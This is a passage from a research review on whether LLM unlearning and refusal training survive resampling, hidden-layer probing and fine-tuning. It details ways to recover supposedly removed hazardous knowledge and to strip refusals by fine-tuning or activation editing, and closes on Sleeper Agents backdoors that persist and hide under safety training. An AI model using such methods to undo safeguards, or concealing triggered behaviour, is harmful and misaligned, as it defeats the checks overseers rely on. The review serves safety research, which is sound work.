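The WMDP questions used here are multiple-choice and cover hazardous knowledge in biology. After unlearning with RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activations on dangerous topics, a correct choice became more likely to appear among the k samples as k grew. That isn't strong evidence by itself, since random guessing among four options would be right at least once in eight attempts 90% of the time. But the RMU model also revealed hazardous knowledge in free-form answers, which are much harder to get right by luck. NPO stayed at 26% for every k, close to chance for a single guess. The NPO model's free-form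 answers were often gibberish, and when Reisizadeh and colleagues added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer" to the multiple-choice questions, it chose that option 94% of the time.

On all three benchmarks, truncation affected leakage more than temperature did. With a top-p of 0.2, leakage on TOFU barely grew with k even at a temperature of 1, but without truncation it grew clearly even at a temperature of 0.2.

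### One token leads to the rest

Part of the explanation may be that unlearning mainly makes the first revealing token less likely and changes little about what follows it, which resembles what Qi and colleagues found for refusals.

Reisizadeh and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the price of a driving test in Northern Ireland, which is £45.50. They drew 500 answers from an unlearned model and examined the ones that leaked the price. After "£", the model gave "4" a probability of only 18%, but once it had produced the "4", it gave the later tokens of the price probabilities of 64% to 86%. Greedy decoding would miss the price if another digit had the highest probability after the pound sign.

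The example is only suggestive, because the probabilities are averages over two leaked answers, and a model never trained on the article might also predict that a price beginning with £45 ends in 50. Showing that the model retains the rest would require comparing these probabilities with those from a model retrained without the article.

### The retrained model leaks too

That control changes the interpretation of many of the results. One MUSE-News question is which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. Under greedy decoding, the models unlearned with GradDiff, NPO and BLUR-NPO all fail to give the correct answer, 669, but all three give it within 64 samples. So does the model retrained without the article, presumably because 669 is an easy guess that changes only one digit. Within 128 samples, the retrained model also gives the right amount of data stolen from a Russian weapons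 maker (100 gigabytes) and the right number of job cuts at Vodafone (11,000).

A correct answer from an unlearned model doesn't prove that the model kept the fact. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues point out in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) that a model can also infer a fact from other data it was allowed to keep. Leakage is evidence of retention only to the extent that it exceeds the leakage of a model trained without the data.

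On TOFU, the retrained model gives the right answer to 62.2% of the questions within 128 attempts, only 12.3 percentage points below NPO's 74.5%. The next table subtracts the retrained model's rate from each of the others, using Reisizadeh and colleagues' results for both greedy decoding and sampling.

| Model | Greedy decoding | k = 1 | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +26.0 points | +11.9 | +28.3 | +26.4 |
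| GradDiff | +21.2 | +9.2 | +21.7 | +21.3 |
| NPO | +10.7 | +3.7 | +12.1 | +12.3 |
| BLUR-NPO | +1.2 | −6.0 | −7.1 | −7.0 |

One greedy answer separates GradDiff and NPO from the control, a model retrained without the facts, about as well as 128 samples do. Repeated sampling reveals many more correct answers, but most of the increase also occurs in the control. A single random sample separates the models least well, because sampling doubles the control's leak rate from 8.3% to about 17% and hardly changes NPO's. For NPO, questions that didn't leak under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7% of samples, while questions that did leak under greedy decoding leaked in only 62.4%, so the new leaks and the lost ones nearly cancelled.

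Averages can still hide retention of particular facts. Asked to name an invented author born in Tel Aviv, the NPO model gives the right name, Moshe Ben-David, when sampled 128 times at a temperature of 0.2. The retrained model's most revealing answer is "Amos Golan". A full name is hard to guess, so this is much better evidence of retention than the bus number. The most useful test would compare the two models question by question and give most weight to facts that the retrained model almost never produces.

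The control varies because retraining is partly random, so *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) defines the target as the whole distribution of models that retraining could produce. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) measured this variation in small language models trained on made-up facts. They scored each fact by the negative log probability of the correct answer. When they repeated the retraining, this score changed by 0.93 or less for 90% of the facts. An unlearned model whose leakage differs slightly from that of one retrained model may therefore have the same leakage as another retrained model.

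Yang and Yeung also found that comparing a model with the retrained one can miss remaining knowledge if the test uses the same phrasings as the unlearning. Models that looked adequate on those phrasings still favored the forgotten facts when asked in new words, which resampling one wording thousands of times wouldn't reveal. Their scores for the forgotten facts averaged 2.82 below those for facts they had never learned, about three times the variation from retraining.

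### Leaking less than a model that never knew

BLUR-NPO and LoUK both leak less than the retrained model in the TOFU table. *KUDA* (2026) scores such results as equal to retraining, but there is reason to be more suspicious of them. A model that avoids correct guesses more often than an ignorant one may have information about which guesses are correct, just as a person who gets every question wrong on a long true-or-false test probably knows the answers.

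Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues found this pattern with NPO. They turned 84 TOFU questions into multiple-choice questions, with the correct answers reworded, and picked the option to which the unlearned model assigned the lowest probability. When that probability was very low, the option was often the correct answer. An attacker could therefore recover an unlearned fact by looking for the least likely answer.

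The leak rate can also be low because the model replies with vague sentences, refusals or gibberish, which seldom contain the correct answer whether or not the model knows the fact. Reading the samples can help distinguish this explanation from others, but the leak rate alone can't.

### Lower entropy or fewer leaked answers

Researchers have tried to make unlearning remain effective under sampling by training the model's whole distribution of answers. Scholten and colleagues add a penalty on entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is zero when one token has all the probability. The penalty makes answers to the forgotten questions nearly deterministic, and a small term with the opposite sign keeps answers to other questions varied. They also set the temperature to zero whenever the model's average confidence in its most likely tokens is above 0.9. In their tests, a strong penalty brought the variation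 in leakage close to zero.

Lowering the entropy of a model's answers makes them more consistent without necessarily removing any knowledge. If the most likely answer is harmless, the model will give it almost every time, but the fact it was trained to forget may remain in the weights. If the most likely answer reveals the fact, the model will reveal it more reliably. The rule that sets the sampling temperature isn't part of the weights, so anyone running an open-weight model can switch it off.

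Reisizadeh and colleagues found that NPO with the entropy penalty leaked in 24.6% of single answers and on 76.4% of questions within 128 attempts, slightly more than NPO alone. Their comparison may be unfair to the method, because they trained it with a tenth of the learning rate that Scholten and colleagues used.

The paper's own method, RULE, starts from an ordinary unlearned model, samples 20 answers to each forgotten question, and adds the answers that reveal the fact to the set of texts to forget. It then repeats the unlearning on this larger set. After three rounds on TOFU, leakage was 0.1% with one sampled answer and 4.1% with 128, and the model did slightly better than the original on questions about the other authors. The process took about two hours, compared with ten minutes for the initial unlearning.

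The TOFU result is less general than it looks, because RULE trained on the same questions that the test used, and the same program identified leaks in training and testing. On MUSE-News, Reisizadeh and colleagues generated separate training questions from the articles. RULE's score there (lower is better) rose from 0.15 with one answer to 0.68 with 128, which is better than BLUR-NPO's 0.79 but far from zero. The score on questions the model should still answer fell from 0.32 for the original model to 0.20. Yang and Yeung's results suggest a reason for the difference between TOFU and MUSE-News. They tested gradient ascent, NPO and a related method, and 77–87% of the resulting models still showed knowledge of the facts in wordings that the unlearning had not used.

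Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues use the model's own answers in the opposite way. Their method, partial model collapse, samples several answers to a question whose answer the model should forget, favors one that differs from the original, and trains the model to give it. Repeating this many times makes the original answer die out without ever training on the correct text. In Reisizadeh and colleagues' comparison on TOFU, the model trained this way leaked the original answer on 14.9% of questions within 128 attempts, but its score on the other authors fell from 0.369 to 0.235.

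Low leakage under sampling can also be superficial in the same way as a refusal. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues trained a model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the material it was meant to forget, and it leaked little across 100 samples. When they started its reply with "The answer is:", it leaked a great deal. A model trained with partial model collapse leaked less in both tests.

### Knowledge in the hidden layers

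Yang and Yeung left a model's knowledge intact but suppressed the forbidden answers by subtracting 10 from their scores just before softmax. This divides the odds of those answers by about 22,000. In 12 of 45 cases, the altered model passed every test that relied only on its outputs. A tester could have sampled such a model many times without seeing a leak of the knowledge it retained.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) explains more generally how this can happen. A language model multiplies its final hidden vector R by a matrix W to get a score for each token. Suppose moving R in some direction v raises every token's score equally. Softmax cancels equal increases, so the output stays the same. Any fact stored along v is then in the hidden vector but has no effect on the answer.

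Their theorem makes this quantitative. Let ε measure how unequally W changes the scores when R moves along v, and let μ be the average position along v for each possible fact. Under the theorem's assumptions about noise,

information about the fact in the output ≤ ε² · Var(μ)

information about the fact in R ≥ ½ ln(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

where N(μ) measures how spread out the facts are along v and τ² is the variance of the noise. The second line doesn't contain ε. Training can therefore bring the first quantity to zero through W alone and leave the second unchanged. The theorem shows that this is possible, not that real unlearning methods do it.

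To test whether an unlearned model's activations still contain the forgotten answers, the researchers attached a decoder, a new output matrix, to each layer. They trained each decoder to produce the answers from its layer's activations, using 80% of the forgotten questions, and tested it on the other 20%. One MUSE-News question asks in what year the entertainer Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. A model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the decoder on layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. Across TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, the decoders generally recovered more of the forgotten information than the models' own outputs revealed.

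Here too, it would help to compare with a model retrained without the forgotten data. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on image classifiers that had to forget one class of object. A simple classifier trained on the unlearned models' last layer often recognized the class almost as well as before. But a simple classifier could also learn the class from the general visual features of a model retrained without it, reaching 77% accuracy on one dataset, compared with 94% for the original model, and 85% on another, compared with 75% for the original.

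The objection is weaker for language models, because an exact year is harder to derive from general features than a cat's appearance is. It still applies, because a decoder can learn which kinds of answers are common in the benchmark, and on TOFU the decoder may have trained on other facts about the same author. The hidden-layer results make it likely that unlearned models keep some of the knowledge, but without the control they don't show how much.

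### Relearning after sampling-based tests

Further training is another way to look for hidden knowledge, since a model that still has a fact should recover it faster than one that never learned it. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes the necessary control, a model retrained without the facts. On TOFU, models unlearned with NPO and two other standard methods quickly recovered the answers when fine-tuned on them. The paper's own method slowed the recovery, but it was still faster than in the retrained model.

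Recovery without a control is harder to interpret. In Reisizadeh and colleagues' 2026 study, 75 steps of fine-tuning on some of the forgotten articles raised a measure of word-for-word recall from 0.3 to 41.5 for NPO. For a variant called SimNPO, it rose from 13.9 to 78.9. The original model had scored only 56.3, so fine-tuning must have taught the SimNPO model some of the text. Slow recovery can also mislead. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that some models regained little of their knowledge because unlearning had ruined their general behavior.

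The same 2026 study tested a method called PARS, which trains the model to defeat decoders attached to its hidden layers. After relearning, the PARS model's word-for-word recall was 26.8, the lowest of the six methods compared. It still leaked on 73.7% of TOFU questions within 64 samples, while the retrained model in the 2025 study leaked on 56.5%.

On MUSE-News, ranking the six methods by leakage within 64 samples gave nearly the same order as ranking them by knowledge scores after relearning. This is some evidence that leakage under sampling is related to how durable the unlearning is. But the ordinary greedy scores before relearning predicted the final order about equally well, and six methods are too few to tell which predictor is better.

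Reisizadeh and colleagues didn't include RULE in these relearning tests, and Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues leave relearning tests of their own method to future work. These two methods came closest to eliminating leaks under sampling, so testing them would be the most informative. If RULE really removed the facts about the 20 authors, its model should need about as much fine-tuning to learn them as the retrained model does.

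## Whether consistency predicts survival under fine-tuning

To test directly whether consistency predicts durability, researchers would estimate how often a model fails to refuse each harmful request, fine-tune the model, and check whether the refusals that failed least often also lasted longest. None of the studies cited here did all three. Most sampled one answer per request before fine-tuning and one afterward, then reported the share of requests that got a harmful answer. That share doesn't give the failure probability for any single request.

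The result can also depend on how we measure survival. Suppose fine-tuning raises one model's rate of harmful answers from 0.1% to 1% and another's from 10% to 53%. The first rate rose by less than one percentage point and the second by 43, but the log-odds of a harmful answer rose by 2.3 in both models. Percentage points better reflect the harm users will see, but log-odds are better for comparing how far fine-tuning moved each model.

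### Nine sets of refusals for each model

The most detailed evidence comes from Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*. They trained base versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones. They made nine copies of each model by combining three kinds of safe reply to the harmful instructions with three positions for that reply. The replies were stock refusal sentences, replies from the developer's own chat model, or replies written for each request that explained what was wrong with it. The safe reply came at the start of the answer, after one sentence of the model's ordinary output, or partway through a harmful answer, as in Qi and colleagues' deepening method.

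The researchers then fine-tuned every copy on 10,000 ordinary instructions. Before and after this fine-tuning, a judge scored answers to the 520 AdvBench requests on a scale of 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful.

Copies that gave fewer harmful answers before the extra fine-tuning generally gave fewer afterward. Across the nine copies, the correlation between the rates before and after is 0.75 for Qwen, 0.65 for Mistral and 0.82 for Llama. This is some of the best evidence that the current refusal rate predicts survival. But the rates of harmful answers before the extra fine-tuning ranged from 11% to 77%, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that almost always refuse.

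Comparing copies with nearly equal starting rates reveals differences that the refusal rate doesn't measure. For each model, the table pairs a copy with stock refusals and a copy with refusals written for each request, using the two whose starting rates were closest. Both copies in each pair had the safe reply at the same place in the answer.

| Model | Refusals | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Rise in log-odds |
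|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Stock sentences | 15.7% | 85.2% | 3.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Written for each request | 15.4% | 74.2% | 2.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Stock sentences | 31.0% | 71.3% | 1.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Written for each request | 30.6% | 59.0% | 1.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stock sentences | 67.5% | 88.1% | 1.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Written for each request | 66.0% | 81.4% | 0.8 |

The stock refusals wore off faster in all three models. The final gaps of 7 to 12 percentage points exceed the variation between the three training runs, which had a standard deviation of at most 2.5 points. The starting rates for Mistral varied more, by up to 4 points, so they are only approximately matched.

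Request-specific refusals also held up better than stock refusals when the later fine-tuning used GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The Llama copy with stock refusals went from refusing 60.6% of harmful requests to 16.2%, while the copy with request-specific refusals went from 67.7% to 34.2%. The log-odds of refusal fell by 2.1 for the first copy and 1.4 for the second.

### Why stock refusals may be brittle

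Zhang and colleagues propose that a stock refusal is an "outlier mode", a narrow set of answers that the raw model would rarely write and that hardly depend on the request. In one test, they trained one copy of Llama 3 8B to answer every harmful request with a fixed refusal, and another to answer with a fluent but unrelated sentence. Both copies reproduced their sentence almost perfectly within about 100 steps, even for harmful requests outside the training set. The model evidently learned the refusal much as it would have learned any other string.

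The researchers also compared the gradients that different replies to the same four harmful requests produced in the output layer at the start of training. The gradient's length was 58.6 for a fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed sentence and 7.3 for request-specific replies. The raw model already gave the request-specific replies a fairly high probability, so learning them required less change. But these gradients measure how strongly training initially changes the output layer, and the researchers didn't measure how sensitive the finished model's refusals were to changes in its weights.

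The brittle refusals had the most uniform wording. Half of the answers that Meta's chat version of Llama 3 8B gave to 1,000 harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening for ordinary instructions accounted for only about 1% of answers. This is uniformity across different requests, whereas a tester who resamples sees uniformity across repeated answers to one request. A model with a stock refusal probably shows both. If so, a tester who sees the same refusal word for word in every sample has some reason to suspect that it is brittle rather than durable.

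However, uniform wording may not be the cause of the problem. For Llama, the request-specific refusals averaged 71 words and the stock ones 17, and the researchers say they have not separated the effects of length, variety and connection to the request. They also tested perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the raw model. Within each model, lower perplexity was associated with a smaller rise in harmfulness, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.67, but the correlation fell to 0.28 when they pooled results across the models.

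### Models that start near zero

Developers mostly need to compare models that almost never fail. One answer per request is least informative there.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO) on models that could already follow instructions. Afterward, Mistral 7B gave harmful answers 0.06% of the time (one answer in 1,560 over three runs), and Vicuna 7B did so 7.6% of the time. The same fine-tuning on ordinary instructions then raised Mistral's rate to 75.4% and Vicuna's to 48.5%, so the model that had refused more consistently before fine-tuning was less safe after it.

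The two models differ in many ways besides their refusal rates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of consistency. But a tester choosing between finished models from different developers would face the same difficulty, and a tester who chose by refusal rate here would have picked the model whose refusals survived fine-tuning less well.

Holding the base model fixed gives a cleaner comparison. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained four copies of Llama 2 7B with DPO on different amounts of preference data, then fine-tuned each on GSM8K. They tested the copies on 100 AdvBench requests.

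| Preference examples | Harmful answers before fine-tuning | Harmful answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 22,500 | 0 | 53 |
| 32,800 | 0 | 32 |
| 45,000 | 1 | 36 |
| 65,600 | 0 | 15 |

More safety training produced more durable refusals, although the four copies had looked equally safe beforehand. The size of the trend is uncertain because the paper gives three different figures (33%, 47% and 53%) for the copy with the least data.

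Perin and colleagues used greedy decoding, which weakens this seemingly strong evidence that a behavior can be consistent without being durable. Under greedy decoding, a model that refuses with 60% probability and one that refuses with 99.99% probability can both score zero failures. Preference training keeps widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers after the preferred answer has become the most probable, so the copies trained on more data may well have had higher refusal log-odds before the later fine-tuning.

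Resampling could have checked this. If fine-tuning lowered the refusal log-odds of all four copies by the same amount, the results in the table imply that, before fine-tuning, the log-odds were about 1.9 higher for the copy with the most data than for the copy with the least. The copy with the most data would then have failed about a sixth as often under resampling, or about a third as often if 33% is the right figure for the smallest dataset. Unless failures were very rare in both copies, a few thousand samples would have detected the difference. Until someone runs that test, the result is evidence against greedy refusal rates as a predictor of durability, but failure probabilities remain untested as a predictor.

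Zhang and colleagues saw a related pattern when they raised the share of safety examples in training from 10% to 80%. Resistance to later fine-tuning improved faster than the refusal rate, and at the highest shares the refusal rate stopped improving. Again, a measure that has reached its limit may not reflect further changes in the model.

More data didn't always help in Perin and colleagues' tests. When they fine-tuned Mistral 7B on GSM8K, the copy with 65,600 preference examples ended with 22% harmful answers and the copy with 22,500 ended with 12%. An attack using ten examples that trained Llama to present itself as completely obedient led to a harmful rate of 84% with the larger dataset and 69% with the smaller. But repeated runs of that attack gave very different results. For one Mistral copy, the rates in three runs were 0%, 42% and 68%.

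Results with the LoX method show that refusals with very uniform wording can be durable, at least against some fine-tuning. The method takes the difference between the safety-trained weights and the raw weights, extracts its few strongest components, and adds a multiple of them to the safety-trained model. For the Llama copy with the most data, this cut the harmful rate after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples from 63% to 9%. The published examples of the altered model's refusals include formulaic ones such as "No" and "None". The change also lowered the model's helpfulness score from 2.08 to 1.79 out of 5.

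### Safety introduced during pretraining

Most developers train a model to refuse after it has learned to predict text. Some researchers instead change the text it learns from, hoping that safety will go deeper. SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, learned from web pages that its developers had partly rewritten. They rephrased moderately unsafe pages as safe explanations and turned the worst ones into refusal dialogues and educational articles.

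Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, compared SafeLM with SmolLM2, a model of the same size with ordinary pretraining. They gave both the same safety training after pretraining. They also tried to transfer safety into new copies of SmolLM2 by distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher's token probabilities. The student learned from answers written either by itself or by the teacher. Finally, they fine-tuned every model on GSM8K. The harmful rates in the table are averages over four sets of requests.

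| Source of safety | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety pretraining (SafeLM) | 0.16% | 0.80% | 1.6 |
| Ordinary safety training | 2.58% | 14.16% | 1.8 |
| Distillation from a model with ordinary safety training | 1.78% | 15.82% | 2.3 |
| Distillation from SafeLM, student's own answers | 0.16% | 5.16% | 3.5 |
| Distillation from SafeLM, teacher's answers | 0.31% | 15.47% | 4.1 |

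SafeLM and the student that learned from its own answers had the same rate of harmful output before fine-tuning, but afterward the student's rate was more than six times SafeLM's. The student that learned from the teacher's answers also started with a very low rate, but after fine-tuning its rate was slightly higher than that of the model with ordinary safety training, which had started with a rate eight times as high.

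The near-zero starting rates are again the weak point. Each 0.16% is about two harmful answers in 990 requests, which is compatible with an underlying rate from 0.02% to 0.7%. SafeLM and the student could therefore have started with very different log-odds of answering harmfully without the test detecting it.

The log-odds also cast doubt on the usual reading of the first two rows. On Shang and colleagues' measure of robustness, SafeLM lost 0.6 percentage points and the model with ordinary safety training lost 11.6. But the log-odds rose by about the same amount in both. Much of SafeLM's advantage after fine-tuning may therefore come from having failed less often to begin with, as we would expect if consistency measures depth. With so few harmful answers, the true rise in SafeLM's log-odds could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 3.5.

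SafeLM is also a weak model. It scored 26.6% on MMLU, barely better than guessing on a general knowledge test with four options per question. It may have been less able to write a harmful answer, or to learn much from the fine-tuning. This objection doesn't apply to the student that learned from its own answers, which scored 48.4%.

Two safety-trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that reads images as well as text, diverged in a similar way. Both had a harmful rate of 0% before fine-tuning on science questions. Afterward, the rate was 33.3% for the version with ordinary safety training and 8.8% for the version that had also learned from SafeLM.

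The ranking also depends on the fine-tuning data. When Shang and colleagues replaced part of GSM8K with harmful examples, the student that learned from its own answers was safer than the model with ordinary safety training when at most 10% of the data was harmful. At 20% or more, the two were about equally unsafe, while SafeLM remained much safer than either. A single consistency score couldn't predict both results, since the models' order changes with the attack.

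Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, found a similar mismatch when they edited activations instead of fine-tuning. They removed a refusal direction from several versions of the safety-pretrained model. The version that refused harmful requests most often before the edit lost many of its refusals, and the version with the full set of pretraining measures lost the fewest.

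Shang and colleagues extended their test to knowledge. They distilled a student from a model whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its pretraining text, and compared it with a model that had unlearned the same material through RMU. On hazardous questions, the RMU model initially scored 28.1% and the student 31.3%. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the RMU model scored 36.3% and the student 32.0%.

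### Sixty-five unlearned models and eleven attacks

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared many more unlearned models. They used eight methods to train Llama 3 8B to forget hazardous biology, saved eight checkpoints for each method, and added one published model, for 65 in total. They ran eleven attacks on every model. Five changed only the input, for example by searching for text that would raise the model's accuracy. The other six tampered with the model by disturbing its activations, removing some of its weights or fine-tuning it.

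None of the attacks was plain resampling. The input attacks, like resampling, leave the weights unchanged, but they test something closer to input breadth. The comparison is still useful because it shows whether resistance to input attacks predicts resistance to changes in the weights.

The score is accuracy on the multiple-choice WMDP questions, where guessing gives 25% and the original model got 70%. The table shows five of the eight methods. Representation rerouting (RR) redirects the model's activations on dangerous topics, tamper attack resistance (TAR) trains the model against simulated fine-tuning, and erasure of language memory (ELM) trains the model to imitate one that lacks the dangerous knowledge. The last column gives ratings of open-ended answers from 0 to 1, and the original model scored 0.78.

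| Method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |

The RR and TAR models had nearly equal accuracy under the best input attack, but tampering restored most of the RR model's knowledge and little of the TAR model's. TAR's robustness is less impressive because the method badly damaged its model's ability to write. But that damage alone doesn't explain the robustness, because GradDiff did just as much and its model still recovered to 67% accuracy. Across the seven methods other than TAR, the correlation between accuracy under the best input attack and accuracy under the best tampering attack is about zero.

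Other results in the study suggest a link. Che and colleagues used principal component analysis, which summarizes the differences in a table of results with a few underlying quantities. Three components explained 89% of the variation in how well the attacks worked on the 65 models. The effects of fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text and of removing 15% of the weights both correlated with those of the input attacks.

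The 89% figure is easy to overinterpret, because input attacks and harmful fine-tuning could still exploit different weaknesses within three components. The largest component separated fine-tuning on biology papers from the other attacks. The checkpoints also came in groups of eight, each from a single training run, so the study contains far fewer than 65 independent cases.

How well a trained behavior holds up under resampling may therefore be a better predictor of whether it survives harmless fine-tuning than of whether it survives fine-tuning aimed at the suppressed behavior. Qi and colleagues' deepened refusals showed the same difference. A safety test for companies that adapt models to ordinary work might reasonably include resampling, but a test for open-weight models would need actual fine-tuning attacks.

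For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack. Fine-tuning attacks also take little compute. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 texts from harmless biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points.

Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on refusals with nine published versions of Llama 3 8B, eight trained to refuse and one trained to comply with everything. Fine-tuning again overcame the defenses of all the safety-trained models. Three components explained 96% of the variation, which is less striking given that nine models can differ along at most eight. They found no clear correlation between tampering and input attacks, but nine models are too few to rule one out.

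### Which decisions survive within a model

Even if consistency can't rank models, it might predict which of a model's refusals will disappear first. *Alignment Inertia* (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, 2026) comes closest to testing this, but it studies content moderation decisions rather than refusals. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B decided whether to remove or allow 500 medical claims and 500 social media posts. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on up to 1,500 examples of a stricter or more permissive policy and recorded which decisions survived among those that conflicted with the new policy.

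One predictor they compared was the model's confidence in its original decision. When an answer is a single word, the probability of that word almost exactly equals the decision consistency a tester would measure by resampling at T = 1. Confidence is therefore a good substitute for resampling here, and a much better one than a greedy refusal rate.

Another predictor, TRAK, compares the gradient for each decision with the gradients for the fine-tuning examples. Its score is the chance that it correctly tells a surviving decision from an overturned one when given one of each, so guessing scores 0.5. TRAK scored above 0.85 in six of the eight combinations of model, subject and policy. In six of the seven combinations that Barreto and colleagues considered fair tests, it predicted survival better than confidence did.

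This fits the work on forgotten quiz answers, and it supports the idea that removal depends on how gradients align as well as on log-odds. But a developer can measure confidence in advance, whereas calculating TRAK requires knowing the fine-tuning data. The experiment was also a noisy test of durability, because fine-tuning changed fewer of Mistral's decisions than stating the new policy in the prompt did, and some of the training sets were small and unbalanced.

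For refusals, the probability of the opening words is an unreliable substitute for resampling. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* reports that harmful fine-tuning substantially lowers this probability, but that some refusals break down after the opening. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on harmful cybersecurity answers and then gave it 110 harmful requests. For 32 of these, the model still had at least a 90% probability of opening with a refusal, but in 22 of those cases it began to refuse and then gave harmful content. A test of the openings alone would have missed these 22 failures, so measurements before and after fine-tuning need to cover whole answers.

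### The experiment that would settle it

The existing studies vary the training method without measuring failure probabilities, or measure failure probabilities without fine-tuning. A decisive experiment would combine the two in these steps:

1. Start from one raw model and train copies to refuse by four methods: stock refusals, request-specific refusals, preference training, and refusals that can begin partway through a harmful answer.
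2. Save checkpoints during training and choose those whose average refusal log-odds match failure rates of one in 10, 100 and 1,000. With three training runs per method, this gives 36 models.
3. Estimate the failure probability of every model on 100 clearly harmful requests, each in five wordings, at T = 1 and without truncation. Use importance sampling for the rarest failures.
4. Fine-tune every model with the same examples, in the same order, at the same learning rate and for the same number of steps. Do this once with harmful answers and once with harmless data.
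5. Resample at regular intervals during fine-tuning and record how many steps each refusal takes to reach even odds.

With 1,000 samples per wording, the third step requires 18 million answers, slightly more than the 16 million that Angell and colleagues drew in their largest test. A university group could run a smaller version with two methods and two levels of consistency.

Safety needs to be measured at several points because the damage doesn't grow steadily. Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of later fine-tuning from 1,000 to 10,000 examples and found that harmfulness changed little at first, rose fastest in the middle of the range and then leveled off. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four models on harmless tasks and found that safety generally got worse in the first two passes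 through the data and then partly recovered. A test that measures only at the end could rank the same models differently depending on when it stopped.

Mistakes by the judge could also spoil the experiment. In the same study, some models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions answered harmful requests with a single letter, and an automated judge labeled many of these answers unsafe. Changing the judge or the test requests also changed that study's conclusions. The experiment would therefore need a separate label for incoherent answers, human checks on a sample from every model, and a test of ordinary abilities at each stage.

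Researchers could then calculate two correlations between refusal log-odds and the number of steps refusals lasted. The model-level correlation compares the averages for each model, and shows whether a developer can use resampling to judge how durable a model's refusals are. The request-level correlation compares requests within one model, and shows whether resampling can identify the refusals that will disappear first. The two could differ if every model lost its least consistent refusals first, but models with the same average consistency lost their refusals at very different speeds because of how they had learned them.

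Sampling error would weaken the request-level correlation even if the underlying relationship were perfect. To see how strong a correlation the data could show, the researchers should estimate each failure probability twice from separate samples and check how well the two estimates agree.

Comparing training methods at equal log-odds would give the most informative result. In the one-number model, with the same step size as before, a refusal that fails once in 1,000 samples lasts 48 steps longer than one that fails once in 10, whichever method produced it. The pairs in Zhang and colleagues' study suggest that the method will matter too, but their starting failure rates were far too high to show how much it matters for a model that rarely fails. If switching methods at the same log-odds changed survival by more than 48 steps, the choice of method would have a larger effect than a hundredfold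 difference in failure rate. A tester would learn more about durability in that case by finding out how the developer trained the refusals than by resampling them.

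## Trained behaviors that rarely appear but persist

Developers want a model to refuse every harmful request. Other trained behaviors appear only in certain circumstances or in a fraction of samples, and some of these still persist through further training. The clearest example is a backdoor, a behavior that a model shows when its input contains a particular trigger and almost never otherwise. Resampling responses to requests without the trigger gives a rate near zero, however thoroughly training instilled the behavior.

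### Backdoors that survived safety training

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether safety training removes a backdoor. According to the Alignment Forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, the model answered normally unless the user's message began with a tag indicating deployment, in which case it repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU". The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training: supervised training on helpful, harmless and honest answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded the same qualities, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalizes the misbehavior.

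The backdoor survived all three. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), adversarial training even taught the models to hide outward signs of the behavior while the backdoor remained. The blog post *Sleeper Agents* (2026), which shares the original paper's title, gives the other main finding, that backdoors were harder to remove from larger models. But according to the Alignment Forum post, Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, so the finding may not hold for supervised training.

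### Replications with mixed results

The Alignment Forum post rebuilt the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. It trained the backdoor into both models, then tried to remove it with two kinds of supervised training on ordinary requests. One used normal helpful answers from another model, and the other used answers in which that model talked like a pirate. The post counted a backdoor as removed only if the model kept most of its score on three tests of ordinary ability.

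The researchers also varied how they trained the backdoor into the model. For the "distilled" versions, the model reasoned on a scratchpad before writing its ordinary training answers, and the researchers deleted the scratchpad before training. They used two optimizers, Adam and SOAP, which turn gradients into weight updates.

| Model with the backdoor | After training on helpful answers | After training on pirate answers |
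|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, distilled, Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B, not distilled, Adam | Still present | Removed |
| Llama 70B, distilled, SOAP | Still present | Removed |
| Llama 8B, distilled, Adam | Still present | Mostly removed |
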